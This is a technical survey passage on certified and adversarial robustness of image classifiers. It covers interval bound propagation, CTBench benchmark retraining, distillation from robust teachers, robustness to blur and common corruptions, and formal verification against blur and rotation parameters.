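The interval term probably makes training with the weak attack less likely to collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to a loss that curves too much inside the ball. A ReLU network can bend only where a unit switches on or off, and interval training reduces the number of units that switch. In CTBench's tests on MNIST at ε = 0.1, the share of switching units in an IBP network was about a third of that in a network trained with EDAC, a strong adversarial method.

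De Palma and Durand (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, used a certified-training loss to improve empirical robustness, without seeking certificates. When tuned for robustness to attacks, the loss prevented catastrophic overfitting in single-step training and, in some settings, closed the gap to multi-step training. They present these results as showing both the usefulness and the limits of the approach, so it isn't a general replacement for PGD.

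### What interval training does to the weights

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* explained why tighter bounds are harder to optimise. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) examined how training makes interval bounds accurate and what drawbacks this has.

They began with networks that have no ReLUs, so that each layer is just a matrix. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂, and inputs that may change by ε, the outputs can change by

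exactly: |W₂W₁|ε
according to intervals: |W₂||W₁|ε

The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Interval bounds take the absolute values first, which prevents this cancellation. Mao and colleagues define tightness as the exact width divided by the interval width, so it is 1 when the intervals are exact. Without its ReLUs, the two-unit network computes (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁. If each input can change by up to 1, the output can change by up to 2, but the intervals allow 4, so the tightness is ½.

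The intervals are exact only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. The two-unit network violates this condition because x₂ reaches the output through one positive path and one negative path.

The rule is very restrictive. Suppose every weight is non-zero and a bright pixel A raises the scores for both "7" and "1". If a bright pixel B raises the score for "7", it must also raise the score for "1", so the network can't use B to tell the two digits apart by raising one score and lowering the other. In a network with 10 inputs and 10 outputs, only 19 of the 100 weight signs could vary independently. This helps explain why IBP networks lose so much clean accuracy.

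With random starting weights, tightness falls polynomially as layers get wider and exponentially as the network gets deeper. IBP training then raises it almost to 1, and experiments with ReLU networks showed the same pattern. After training, however, wider networks improved the best certified accuracies, while deeper ones did not.

Methods such as SABR raise tightness less than plain IBP but certify more images. In CTBench's comparison at small ε, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to zero. Making the intervals exact is therefore one way to make a network verifiable, but it can lower certified accuracy when a good verifier is available. At large ε the relationship was much less clear, and carelessly reducing the interval term could lower certified accuracy.

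### CTBench and the shrinking gains

Before CTBench, papers usually compared new methods with results copied from older papers, whose networks were less tuned and sometimes evaluated with a weaker verifier. CTBench retrained the main methods in one library, using the same seven-layer network design and the same verifier, MN-BaB, for all of them.

Mao and colleagues also corrected a common fault in how programs implement batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over a batch. Published programs often used one set of averages for the attack and another for the clean loss, so the network effectively changed partway through a training step. CTBench uses the same averages for the whole step. To reduce overfitting, the researchers strengthened a penalty on large weights until training and validation performance roughly matched.

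The table shows certified accuracy in the original publications and after retraining.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% → 55.99% | 34.97% → 35.28% | 17.87% → 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% → 57.11% | 33.38% → 32.59% | 17.93% → 22.14% |
| SABR | 62.84% → 63.61% | 35.13% → 35.34% | 20.46% → 20.96% |
| TAPS | 61.56% → 61.27% | 35.10% → 35.25% | 20.82% → 21.58% |
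| STAPS | 62.98% → 64.21% | 34.65% → 35.11% | 22.16% → 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% → 64.41% | 35.44% → 35.41% | 26.09% → 27.73% |

The claimed gains shrank by different amounts depending on ε. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 10.4 points to 8.4 at 2/255, still a large gain, and from 0.5 points to 0.1 at 8/255. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best recent method's lead over IBP fell from 52 certified digits in 10,000 to 15 after retraining. Some rankings also changed. On TinyImageNet, retuned CROWN-IBP, a 2019 method, overtook SABR and TAPS.

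The newer methods still improve clean accuracy at 8/255, where MTL-IBP reached 54.28% and IBP 48.51%. But the same network design reached 91.27% with ordinary training, about 37 percentage points more than with MTL-IBP.

Certified training gives much tighter bounds on robust accuracy than adversarial training does. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network's robust accuracy lies between 35.41% and 36.02%. The PGD-trained network scored 35.93% under AutoAttack, so it is at most about as robust as the MTL-IBP network, although its clean accuracy was 24 points higher. EDAC reached 42.48% under attack, more than any of the certified methods, but the verifier could again prove nothing about the first ten images.

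The methods also tend to fail on the same pictures. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 test digits had no certificate from any of the six networks. If the failures had been independent, essentially no digits would have failed on all six. Some digits seem hard for every method, and Mao and colleagues suggest introducing training pictures in order of difficulty.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

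Even after retuning, it is unclear which settings to compare. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the original MTL-IBP network had 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, while CTBench's had 78.82% and 64.41%, so neither is better on both measures. A new method with 79.5% and 64.0% could be presented as an improvement, with higher certified accuracy than the first network and higher clean accuracy than the second, even if MTL-IBP with other settings would beat it on both.

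Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue for comparing each method's Pareto front, the set of results where raising one accuracy means lowering the other. CTBench had tuned for certified accuracy alone, and De Palma and colleagues had tuned for the sum of the two accuracies. Most other papers don't say what they tuned for.

Kaulen and colleagues found the fronts using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. They varied all the important settings together, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase and the strength of the attack. Fully verifying every candidate would have taken too long, so they used a fast, incomplete verifier during the search and saved full verification for the final assessment. They ran each search three times and merged the fronts.

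For most methods, this search found settings that beat the published ones on both measures. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress in recent years has been much smaller than it appears from the papers, especially at larger ε. No method was best everywhere. SABR was generally better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high, which could not be seen from single results.

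This is a better way to compare methods, though a search over so many settings can still favour a method whose good settings are easy to find. It also leaves the choice of trade-off to the user, who may care much more about one kind of error than the other.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 try to recover some of the lost clean accuracy with distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same design as the student.

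*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, the values just before the last layer. The method, CC-Dist, compares the teacher's features on the clean image with the student's features on altered versions of it. The largest possible distance between them is too hard to compute, but an attack gives a lower estimate and interval bounds give an upper bound. CC-Dist interpolates between the two with the same α as CC-IBP and adds the result to the CC-IBP loss.

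AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, imitates the teacher's class probabilities instead. It minimises

(1 − α) · KL( teacher on x, student on attacked x ) + α · L(m_interval)

The KL term, familiar from TRADES, replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP. The interval loss stays the same.

The teacher gives the student a finite target for its margin. If the teacher assigns 90% to "7" and 10% to "1", the first term is smallest when the student's margin on the attacked picture is ln 9, or about 2.2. With ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the margin. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother.

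The student must be trained on attacked images to be robust. When Melis and colleagues removed the interval term and trained the student to match the teacher on clean images only, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.72% at 2/255, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. At 8/255, the student's accuracy was 0.52%.

This table gives clean and then certified accuracy. The IBP and MTL-IBP figures come from CTBench.

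| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

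Distillation raises certified accuracy over MTL-IBP by less than one percentage point in every column. It mainly improves clean accuracy, especially on TinyImageNet, where CC-Dist gains nearly eight percentage points. CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy than AD-CERT but lower certified accuracy, so the two methods may just be at different points on similar trade-off curves.

Melis and colleagues also compared the two methods in a single setup and reported certified accuracy up to 5.4 points higher for AD-CERT. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where their CC-Dist network reached 59.80% certified accuracy, almost five points less than De Palma's own network. They had trained it with the settings chosen for AD-CERT and a different teacher, and they acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. The half-point difference in the table is probably the fairer estimate.

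Tuning may matter as much as the teacher. One of the networks that Kaulen verified for the 2026 competition, also trained with an interval-based method, had 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. That is higher on both measures than anything in the table, though differences in the network or the verification limits could explain part of the lead.

Large perturbations remain the hardest case. At ε = 8/255, the AD-CERT student's clean accuracy was almost 20 points below its teacher's, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was five points lower. SortNet, a 2022 design, has the best certified accuracy at this ε, about 4.5 points above AD-CERT. It limits the network's ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant with special sorting units and doesn't require training a ReLU network with interval bounds. At the smaller values of ε, it does much worse than the newer methods.

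## How networks trained on additive noise respond to other changes, 2018–2026

A certificate for a ball around a picture no longer applies once blur or fog moves the picture outside the ball. The network may still label the altered picture correctly, but only a test can show whether it does. Missing guarantees and low accuracy are therefore separate problems.

### How far blur moves a pixel

In a row of pixels that goes from black to white (0, 0, 1, 1), a simple blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, so the second pixel rises from 0 to 1/3 and the third falls from 1 to 2/3. If the blur is applied gradually, with each pixel moving a fraction t of the way to its blurred value, the second pixel has the value t/3, which exceeds 8/255 once t passes 0.094. An ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 therefore covers about the first 9% of the blur.

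Euclidean certificates don't cover much more. Suppose the edge runs the full height of a black-and-white picture in CIFAR-10 format. The blur changes 192 values (two columns of 32 pixels in three colours) by t/3 each, so its Euclidean length is 4.6t. The usual test radius for Lipschitz networks, 36/255, covers 3% of this blur. Smoothing with σ = 0.5 covers at most 41%, even if all 100,000 votes agree.

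The ℓ∞ ball needs a radius of at least 1/3, or 85 grey levels, to include the full blur. As t goes from 0 to 1, the blur produces at most about 260,000 different pictures, because each of the 3,072 values crosses no more than 85 levels. A ball of that radius contains more than 10^5900 pictures, including a plain grey square if all the photograph's values are between 43 and 212. No classifier could therefore be right on the whole ball around every such photograph, though being right on every blurred copy may be easy.

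Blur hardly changes smooth areas, because each pixel there is already close to the average of its neighbours. But the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel, so a single sharp edge is enough to put the blurred image outside the ℓ∞ ball.

### Attacks with structure

Engstrom and colleagues (2017) attacked networks using only rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. The attack has only three parameters, so they could try a grid of combinations and keep the worst. On ImageNet this cut an ordinary network's accuracy from about 76% to 31%. Gradient attacks, which work well inside ℓp balls, did not reliably find the worst rotation, and training on ℓ∞ attacks helped little.

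Colour changes can be just as damaging. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images without changing their brightness. Zimmerli and colleagues report that this could push accuracy below 10%.

*Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2020) gave the attacker more freedom but still favoured structured changes. It limited the nuclear norm of the change, which is the sum of its singular values when one colour channel is written as a matrix. Regular patterns have a small nuclear norm. In a 32 × 32 channel, stripes that change every pixel by *a* have a nuclear norm of 32*a*, while speckle of the same strength with random signs has one of about 154*a*. A limit of 3 therefore allows stripes of 24 grey levels but speckle of only 5.

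At each step, the attack by Kazemi and colleagues computes the gradient, keeps only its largest singular component and moves the picture towards that pattern. The resulting pictures look blurred. For one CIFAR-10 picture, a budget of 3 was enough to change the label. They report success rates comparable to those of FGSM and PGD when the changes are faint.

They also warn that ℓp certificates may mean little for such changes, and a calculation supports this. No pixel can change by more than the perturbation's nuclear norm, so an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 implies a nuclear-norm certificate, but its radius is only 0.031, about a hundredth of that budget. This attack is still harsher than real blur, because the attacker chooses the pattern freely instead of following a fixed rule as a lens does.

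Kang and colleagues (2019) tested adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes with 32 attacks of five types. Robustness to one type of attack did not always carry over to another, and training against one type sometimes made a network less robust to another. How well robustness carried over also depended on the size of the perturbations, so testing at a single size could be misleading.

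### Trade-offs that training cannot remove

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that some conflicts between types of attack are unavoidable in a simple statistical setting. The labels are +1 and −1, and each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. In a simplified version, the strong feature always equals the label. Each of 10,000 weak features is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.05 times the label. Their sum is a very reliable guide to the label, because it averages 500 times the label with a standard deviation of 100.

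An ℓ∞ attacker who may change every feature by 0.1 can move each weak mean from +0.05 to −0.05, so the weak features point to the wrong label. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can instead flip the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists the ℓ∞ attack, and one that uses only the weak features resists the ℓ1 attack.

No classifier resists both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attack. Suppose an input's strong feature is +1 and its weak features average −0.05. The input could be an example labeled +1 after the ℓ∞ attack or one labeled −1 after the ℓ1 attack, and the two cases have exactly the same statistics. If the labels are equally common, any answer is right only half the time.

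Networks trained on photographs also show a large gap, though photographs needn't behave like this toy problem. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, tested CIFAR-10 networks against an attacker who could pick an ℓ∞ change of 0.031, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 or an ℓ1 change of 12. Networks trained with four leading ℓ∞ methods kept only about 15% to 20% accuracy. This is less surprising given that the ℓ2 attacker can change one value by 16 times the ℓ∞ limit, and the ℓ1 attacker can turn 12 values from black to white.

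One response is to train on the union of the three sets. MSD, a method by Maini and colleagues, tries all three types of perturbation at each attack step and keeps the most harmful. With 50 steps, it reached 47% accuracy against the union, but training took about ten times as long as ordinary PGD training. With only 5 steps, both training time and accuracy fell to about the level of ordinary PGD training.

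Patil and colleagues looked for a method that needed less computation. In an ordinary ResNet-18, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks spread over almost all of about 3,000 directions. In a network trained with TRADES on ℓ∞ attacks alone, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks fell mostly within the same 250 directions. This suggested that training on ℓ∞ attacks already provides some robustness to the other two types.

SNAP adds random noise to the input during ℓ∞ training and learns how much each pixel should get, keeping the total fixed. At test time it averages the network's outputs over the noise. This added 14 to 20 points of accuracy against the union for about 10% more training time. That is a good gain for so little extra training, but the networks still reach only about 40% at best, below MSD's 47%, and it is easy to overestimate defences that use random noise. The union contains only additive changes within norm balls,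 so accuracy against it doesn't measure how well a network handles rotation.

### Corruptions that nobody chose

ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) are the standard tests for image changes that aren't chosen to fool a network, such as those caused by weather or cheap cameras. They apply noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults to test pictures at five severities. The usual score averages results over 15 corruptions, and four more are available. Researchers are not supposed to train networks on any of them.

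Zimmerli and colleagues tested their 36 models on ImageNet-C. They list none of the models as trained on noise or attacks, so the results show how data and model size affect robustness without such training. The figures below give the share of clean accuracy that each model lost.

| Model | Training pictures | Parameters | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 26 million | 16.4% | 36.9% | 65.4% |
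| Swin-L | 1.2 million | 197 million | 7.6% | 15.5% | 31.5% |
| SigLIP-B | 22 billion | 203 million | 14.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% |
| DINOv2-S | 142 million | 23 million | 9.2% | 24.9% | 53.3% |
| DINOv2-G | 142 million | 1,140 million | 3.3% | 7.9% | 19.0% |

SigLIP-B was trained on about 18,000 times as many images as Swin-L but lost twice as much accuracy at severity 5, though the two also differ in architecture and training method. The two DINOv2 models were trained on the same dataset, and the larger one lost far less accuracy than the smaller.

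Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fit all the alterations in the study, not just ImageNet-C. When they separated the effects of model size and data, ten times as many parameters was associated with a failure rate 12.5 points lower, while ten times as much data was associated with a rate only 0.5 points lower. Most of the apparent benefit of data in their simpler fit therefore came from model size.

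Some global changes cause few errors in ordinary networks. When the same researchers multiplied pixel intensities by a random factor between 0.1 and 1.9, ResNet-50 misclassified only 2.8% of the images it had classified correctly before. Training on noise can therefore make a network worse at handling changes it already handles well.

### Fine detail and slow shading

Yin and colleagues (2019) found that training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made networks more robust to some corruptions, such as noise and blur, but less robust to others, such as fog and changes in contrast.

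Yin and colleagues explained the pattern with spatial frequencies. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from gradual shading (low frequency) to fine stripes (high frequency). They added one wave at a time to test pictures, always at the same strength. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training on noise and adversarial training both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest.

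White noise has equal power at every frequency, while most of the power in a photograph is in slow shading. If a wave has power S in the photographs and the noise has power N, the best linear estimate of the clean wave multiplies the noisy one by

S / (S + N)

With N = 1, slow shading with a power of 100 keeps 99% of its strength, while fine stripes with a power of 0.25 keep only 20%. A network trained to classify noisy pictures will likewise learn to rely on shading and ignore fine stripes.

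A network trained on additive noise loses little when blur weakens fine stripes. The three-pixel average described earlier leaves a wave 32 pixels long at 99% of its strength, but it cuts alternating one-pixel black and white stripes to a third of their strength and swaps their colours. Fog and changes in contrast mostly alter gradual shading, which the network depends on more after training with noise.

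A network trained on additive noise can handle blur well because blur removes detail that the network no longer uses. It has no guarantee against blur, though, because the blurred picture lies far outside the ball used in training.

Rusak and colleagues (2020) seemed to find the opposite. They trained a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise and on speckle noise, which is stronger in bright pixels. With careful tuning, this simple training matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C and helped with corruptions the network had never seen.

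The two findings are compatible because the benchmark score is an average. Suppose noise training adds 20 points on each of the three noise corruptions and 5 on each of the four blurs, subtracts 10 on each of fog and contrast, and leaves the other six unchanged. The average over all 15 corruptions rises by 4 points, even though the network does worse on fog and contrast.

The amount of noise used in training probably matters too. If the noise power in the formula falls from 1 to 0.05, the fine stripes keep 83% of their strength instead of 20%, so training puts less pressure on the network to discard them. Mixing clean pictures into training should have a similar effect, and Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues found that a small share of noisy pictures gave most of the benefit against noise.

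Noise training is a reasonable default for someone who expects a broad mixture of corruptions, but the fog score is more relevant to someone who mainly expects fog. Yin and colleagues recommended training on more varied changes, and found that AutoAugment, a collection of automatically chosen image edits, gave the best results on CIFAR-10-C at the time.

### Noise shaped to fit the change

Preble and colleagues also tested their small Fashion-MNIST network on motion blur, shaping the correlated noise to the blur instead of to an attack. These are the accuracies at the second-highest blur severity.

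| Noise in the second layer | Accuracy under motion blur |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Uncorrelated, equal variance | 29% |
| Uncorrelated, variance set separately for each unit | 29% |
| Correlated, as under motion blur | 64% |

Preble and colleagues found that uncorrelated noise didn't help at all. But they had frozen the first two layers before adding the noise, so those layers couldn't learn to disregard fine detail. Ordinary noise training changes every layer, so the result may be weaker evidence against Yin and colleagues than it looks.

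The correlated noise more than doubled accuracy, but calculating the correlations required blurred pictures. For most natural changes, noise shaped to match a different change gave little or no benefit. No type of noise worked against elastic distortion, which warps the picture.

Attacks were much more alike, and noise shaped to one gradient attack worked about equally well against the others. Noise shaped to the effects of Gaussian noise on the input did almost as well against weak attacks and slightly better against strong ones. At ε = 0.18, it gave 33% accuracy under AutoPGD, compared with 25% for noise shaped to AutoPGD itself. This fits the half-space picture of Ford and colleagues, in which errors under Gaussian noise and errors under attack have the same cause.

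The benefit of training directly on a structured change can be just as specific. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images, half of them overlaid with a faint coloured mask of polygons. On ten easy ImageNet classes under a much denser mask, the fine-tuned network was 87% accurate, the original network 26% and people 93%. The benefit carried over to masks with other shapes and to a rotated mask, but much less to masks in new colours.

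### Certified networks on corrupted pictures

Mao and colleagues tested their certified and adversarially trained networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 corruptions to handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10-C. The training data included none of these corruptions.

On MNIST-C, certified training did better than ordinary training on every corruption except brightness, where adversarial training failed too. Certified training did better than adversarial training on digits reduced to their outlines, but worse on digits with a stripe across them. Networks with higher certified accuracy were not consistently better on corrupted digits, and the ε used in training rarely made much difference.

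On both datasets, robust training helped with blur, noise and pixelation, but ordinary networks did better with changes in brightness and contrast. Mao and colleagues suggest that robust training helps near the original picture, and that global changes fall outside this region. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because blurring a sharp edge also moves a picture far outside the region, while a small change in contrast stays inside it. The frequency account fits better because it predicts gains on blur and losses on contrast.

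The CIFAR-10-C results also depend heavily on the measure. Mao and colleagues divide accuracy on corrupted pictures by accuracy on clean ones, which favours networks that do badly on clean pictures. Their MTL-IBP network for ε = 8/255 gets 54% of clean pictures right, against 91% for the ordinary network. Even if a corruption did not reduce the MTL-IBP network's accuracy, the ordinary network would label more of the corrupted pictures correctly unless it lost over 40% of its accuracy. For the network trained at 2/255, that threshold is 14%. On MNIST the measure is fair, because all the networks get about 99% of clean digits right.

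These accuracies are not guaranteed, even for a certified network. In the earlier example, a certificate for the clean picture covers only the first 9% of the blur. But a verifier can also certify balls around blurred copies of the picture. Each ball of radius 8/255 covers 9% of the blur on either side of its centre, so six well-placed balls cover all of it. If the network passes all six checks with the correct label, it is provably robust to every strength of that blur. This works because pixel values change gradually and linearly as the blur increases. Rotation changes them much more abruptly, so the same approach would need many more balls.

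## Verification and training for blur, rotation and other structured changes, 2018–2026

Since about 2018, verification researchers have described structured changes by their few parameters and had the verifier search over those. Blur, for example, can be described by one parameter, its strength. Covering the blurred copies of an image with overlapping balls requires proving more than necessary, because each ball contains every pattern of small changes around one blurred copy.

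### A layer that makes the change

The usual method adds a layer in front of the network. This layer takes the parameter as input, computes the altered picture and passes it to the original network. A verifier treats the two as one larger network and tries to prove that the margin stays positive for every allowed parameter value. Existing verifiers need no changes as long as the added layer contains only operations they already handle. Brückner and Lomuscio trace the idea to *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, the 2018 paper that defined robustness to changes of position and colour.

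Brightness is the simplest case. Adding b to every pixel of a picture x gives

x′ = x + b · (1, 1, …, 1)

A brightness change, x + b, is a linear layer whose only input is b. Its weights are all 1, and the picture x is the bias. Contrast, μ + c(x − μ), works the same way, with c as the input, x − μ as the weights and μ as the bias. The picture is stored in the layer, so every new picture needs its own layer and proof.

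The two-unit network from earlier sections illustrates the benefit. Its output is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), its margin is 2.5 − y, and the unaltered input is (0, 0). A brightness change b between −1 and 1 sets both inputs to b, so the first unit outputs ReLU(2b) and the second always outputs 0. The network's output is therefore at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5.

Even interval bounds can prove this if the verifier first multiplies the brightness layer into the network's first layer. Both are linear, so the result is a single linear layer with weights 2 and 0. If the verifier computes separate ranges for x₁ and x₂, it loses the constraint that they are equal and gets the same useless bound of −1.5 as before. Linear bounds avoid this problem because the verifier substitutes back through the layers until the bounds are written in terms of b.

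A single parameter also makes it feasible to split the input range, which is impractical with 3,072 separate pixel values. Halving the range of b ten times creates 1,024 cases, each about a thousandth as wide as the original. As b changes, the image moves along a straight line in pixel space, and a ReLU network's margin along that line is piecewise linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* shows how to find all of the linear pieces exactly.

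### Why rotation needs extra bounds

Rotation has one parameter too, but no linear layer can compute the rotated picture from the angle. To rotate a picture by an angle θ, a program finds the point in the original that each new pixel comes from. This point usually falls between pixels, so the program averages the four nearest values, giving closer ones more weight. Ten pixels from the centre, the point moves by about one pixel for every 6 degrees of rotation. The new pixel's value follows a curve as θ changes, with kinks where the point crosses from one group of four pixels into the next.

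Suppose a white line one pixel wide crosses a black background, one pixel away from that point. As the picture turns by about 11 degrees, the pixel goes from black to white and back to black. A straight line that bounds the pixel's brightness from above has to reach 1 in the middle, and the best straight line below it is 0. Averaged over the range of angles, these two bounds are no tighter than the plain interval from 0 to 1.

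The verifier can tighten the bound by building it from several line segments. Here, two segments describe the top of the curve almost exactly. Alternatively, it can split the range of angles at the peak, since the curve is nearly straight on each side.

The bounds must also hold at angles nobody has tried. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, handles this as follows:

1. Compute each pixel's value at a sample of angles.
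2. Fit one straight line as closely as possible above the sampled values and another below them.
3. Limit how far the true curve could cross each line between samples, using the fastest rate at which the gap between curve and line can change. Search more finely where this limit is too loose.
4. Move each line outwards by that amount.

For example, if the gap can change by at most 10 per radian and the samples are 0.001 radians apart, the curve can't cross the line by more than 0.005. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* kept the sampling and the correction but replaced the single lines with piecewise linear bounds.

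The verifier then receives the angle and a narrow band around each pixel's value. Each pixel can vary independently within its band, which reintroduces some of the looseness of the ℓ∞ ball, in proportion to the width of the bands.

### Adding noise to the parameters

Randomized smoothing can also add noise to the parameters of a transformation. To certify a brightness change, the program shifts the brightness of each copy of the image by a random amount, with standard deviation σ, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. The smoothing theorem then applies to the brightness shift, so no further shift smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the result.

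With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, that allows a brightness shift of 0.26, about a quarter of the way from black to white, for a picture of any size. With independent noise on every pixel, the same σ and p give a Euclidean radius of 0.26. But a brightness shift of b changes a CIFAR-10 picture by a Euclidean distance of about 55b, so the certificate covers shifts only up to 0.005.

The proof relies on the fact that two successive brightness shifts amount to a single brightness shift. Gaussian blurs combine in a similar way. Rotations of a digital picture do not, because each turn interpolates the pixels, so turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 makes it softer than turning it once by 15. For rotations, the program has to certify many sampled angles and bound the interpolation error between neighbouring ones, much as DeepG does. By 2021, this approach had certified 30.4% of ImageNet test pictures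 against all rotations of up to 30 degrees.

Camera movement is harder still because near objects shift further across the picture than distant ones when a camera moves sideways, so the picture alone doesn't determine the new view. The first smoothing method for camera motion had to project a dense three-dimensional model of the scene into a new frame for each sampled camera position. In a simulated indoor setting, it certified over 80% of pictures against movements of up to 10 centimetres along the direction of view, or turns of up to 7 degrees around it.

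*Pixel-Wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness Against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, 2024) reduces the number of projected frames needed for certification by dividing the range of camera movements evenly and bounding the projection error within each part. The method reached a certified accuracy of about 80% with 30% of the projected frames. A more general version needs only the three-dimensional points visible in a single frame, but these points still require depth measurements, which an ordinary camera doesn't supply.

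### Bounding each blurred pixel separately

Motion blur can be simulated without a model of the scene if the whole image blurs uniformly. It is also a realistic threat. *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presented an attack disguised as natural motion blur, and warned that unintentional blur can also harm a network's performance.

A program blurs a picture by convolution with a small grid of weights called a kernel. In 2022, Mziou-Sallami and Adjed tried to verify networks against every averaging kernel of a given size at once. According to Brückner and Lomuscio, the method finds the smallest and largest values in each pixel's neighbourhood, since an average must lie between them. It then gives these ranges to an ordinary verifier, which treats each pixel as if it could vary independently. Even for 3 × 3 kernels, the method verified at most 30%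 of pictures, and in the worst case none, on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

The ranges are exact for each pixel, so the problem comes from treating the pixels as independent. In the earlier row of pixels 0, 0, 1, 1, with a kernel three pixels wide, both middle pixels have a 0 and a 1 in their neighbourhoods, so each can range from 0 to 1. These ranges allow the middle pixels to swap values, giving 0, 1, 0, 1. No averaging kernel can produce that row, because the second pixel receives only the kernel's right-hand weight, while the third receives that weight plus the central one and is therefore always at least as bright.

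When Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented this method, it verified nothing on any of their four benchmarks, which included a ResNet-18. The verifier found a counterexample for almost every picture. Such a counterexample may well be a picture that no blur could create, like the row with swapped pixels, so an "unsafe" result from this method doesn't show that a blur can fool the network.

### One number for the strength of the blur

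Brückner and Lomuscio instead fix the type of blur and let only its strength z vary, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full blur). They write the kernel as

K(z) = Az + B

Here B is the identity kernel, with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere, which leaves the picture unchanged. A is the full blur kernel minus the identity. For a 3 × 3 motion blur at 45 degrees, the full kernel has three entries of 1/3 along a diagonal. At strength z, the centre is 1 − 2z/3, the two corners on that diagonal are z/3 each and the other six entries are zero. The entries add up to 1 at every strength, so the blur doesn't brighten or darken the picture.

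Convolution is linear, so for a picture I,

I ∗ K(z) = (I ∗ A)z + I ∗ B

The program convolves the picture once with A and once with B. The first result becomes the weights of the extra layer, and the second, which is just the original picture, becomes its bias. For the row 0, 0, 1, 1 and a three-pixel average, I ∗ A is (0, 1/3, −1/3, 0), if the values at the ends repeat beyond the edges. The layer then outputs

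(0, z/3, 1 − z/3, 1)

The two middle pixels now move together, and no value of z swaps them.

They tested this on a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters, using 50 CIFAR-10 pictures that it classified correctly. The table shows how many of the 50 they proved safe against a box blur, which averages the pixels under the kernel equally. Each column gives a maximum blur strength, and the proof covers every strength from zero up to that maximum.

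| Kernel size | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 46 | 45 | 43 | 37 | 32 |
| 5 × 5 | 46 | 42 | 35 | 24 | 22 |
| 7 × 7 | 46 | 42 | 38 | 22 | 14 |
| 9 × 9 | 46 | 43 | 37 | 22 | 10 |

None of these queries timed out, so each picture without a proof has a blurred copy that the network gets wrong. Certified accuracy therefore equals true robust accuracy for these 50 pictures, which almost never happens with ℓ∞ balls on a network of this size. Each set of 50 took between one and just over four hours to check.

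This network provably classifies 32 of the 50 pictures correctly across the entire 3 × 3 box blur, even though no classifier could be correct throughout ℓ∞ balls large enough to contain the full blur of ordinary photographs.

The numbers have to fall from left to right, because each range of strengths contains the previous one. They needn't fall from top to bottom, because a weak 9 × 9 blur isn't a stronger version of a weak 5 × 5 blur. At a strength of 0.6, the larger kernel caused fewer failures.

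The type of change mattered as much as its size. These figures show how many problems were proved safe for 9 × 9 kernels at full strength, out of 45 from small fully connected MNIST networks and the 50 for the ResNet-18.

| Change | MNIST, out of 45 | CIFAR-10, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 9 | 10 |
| Motion blur, 0° (horizontal) | 26 | 19 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 16 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 90° (vertical) | 36 | 17 |
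| Motion blur, 135° | 13 | 21 |
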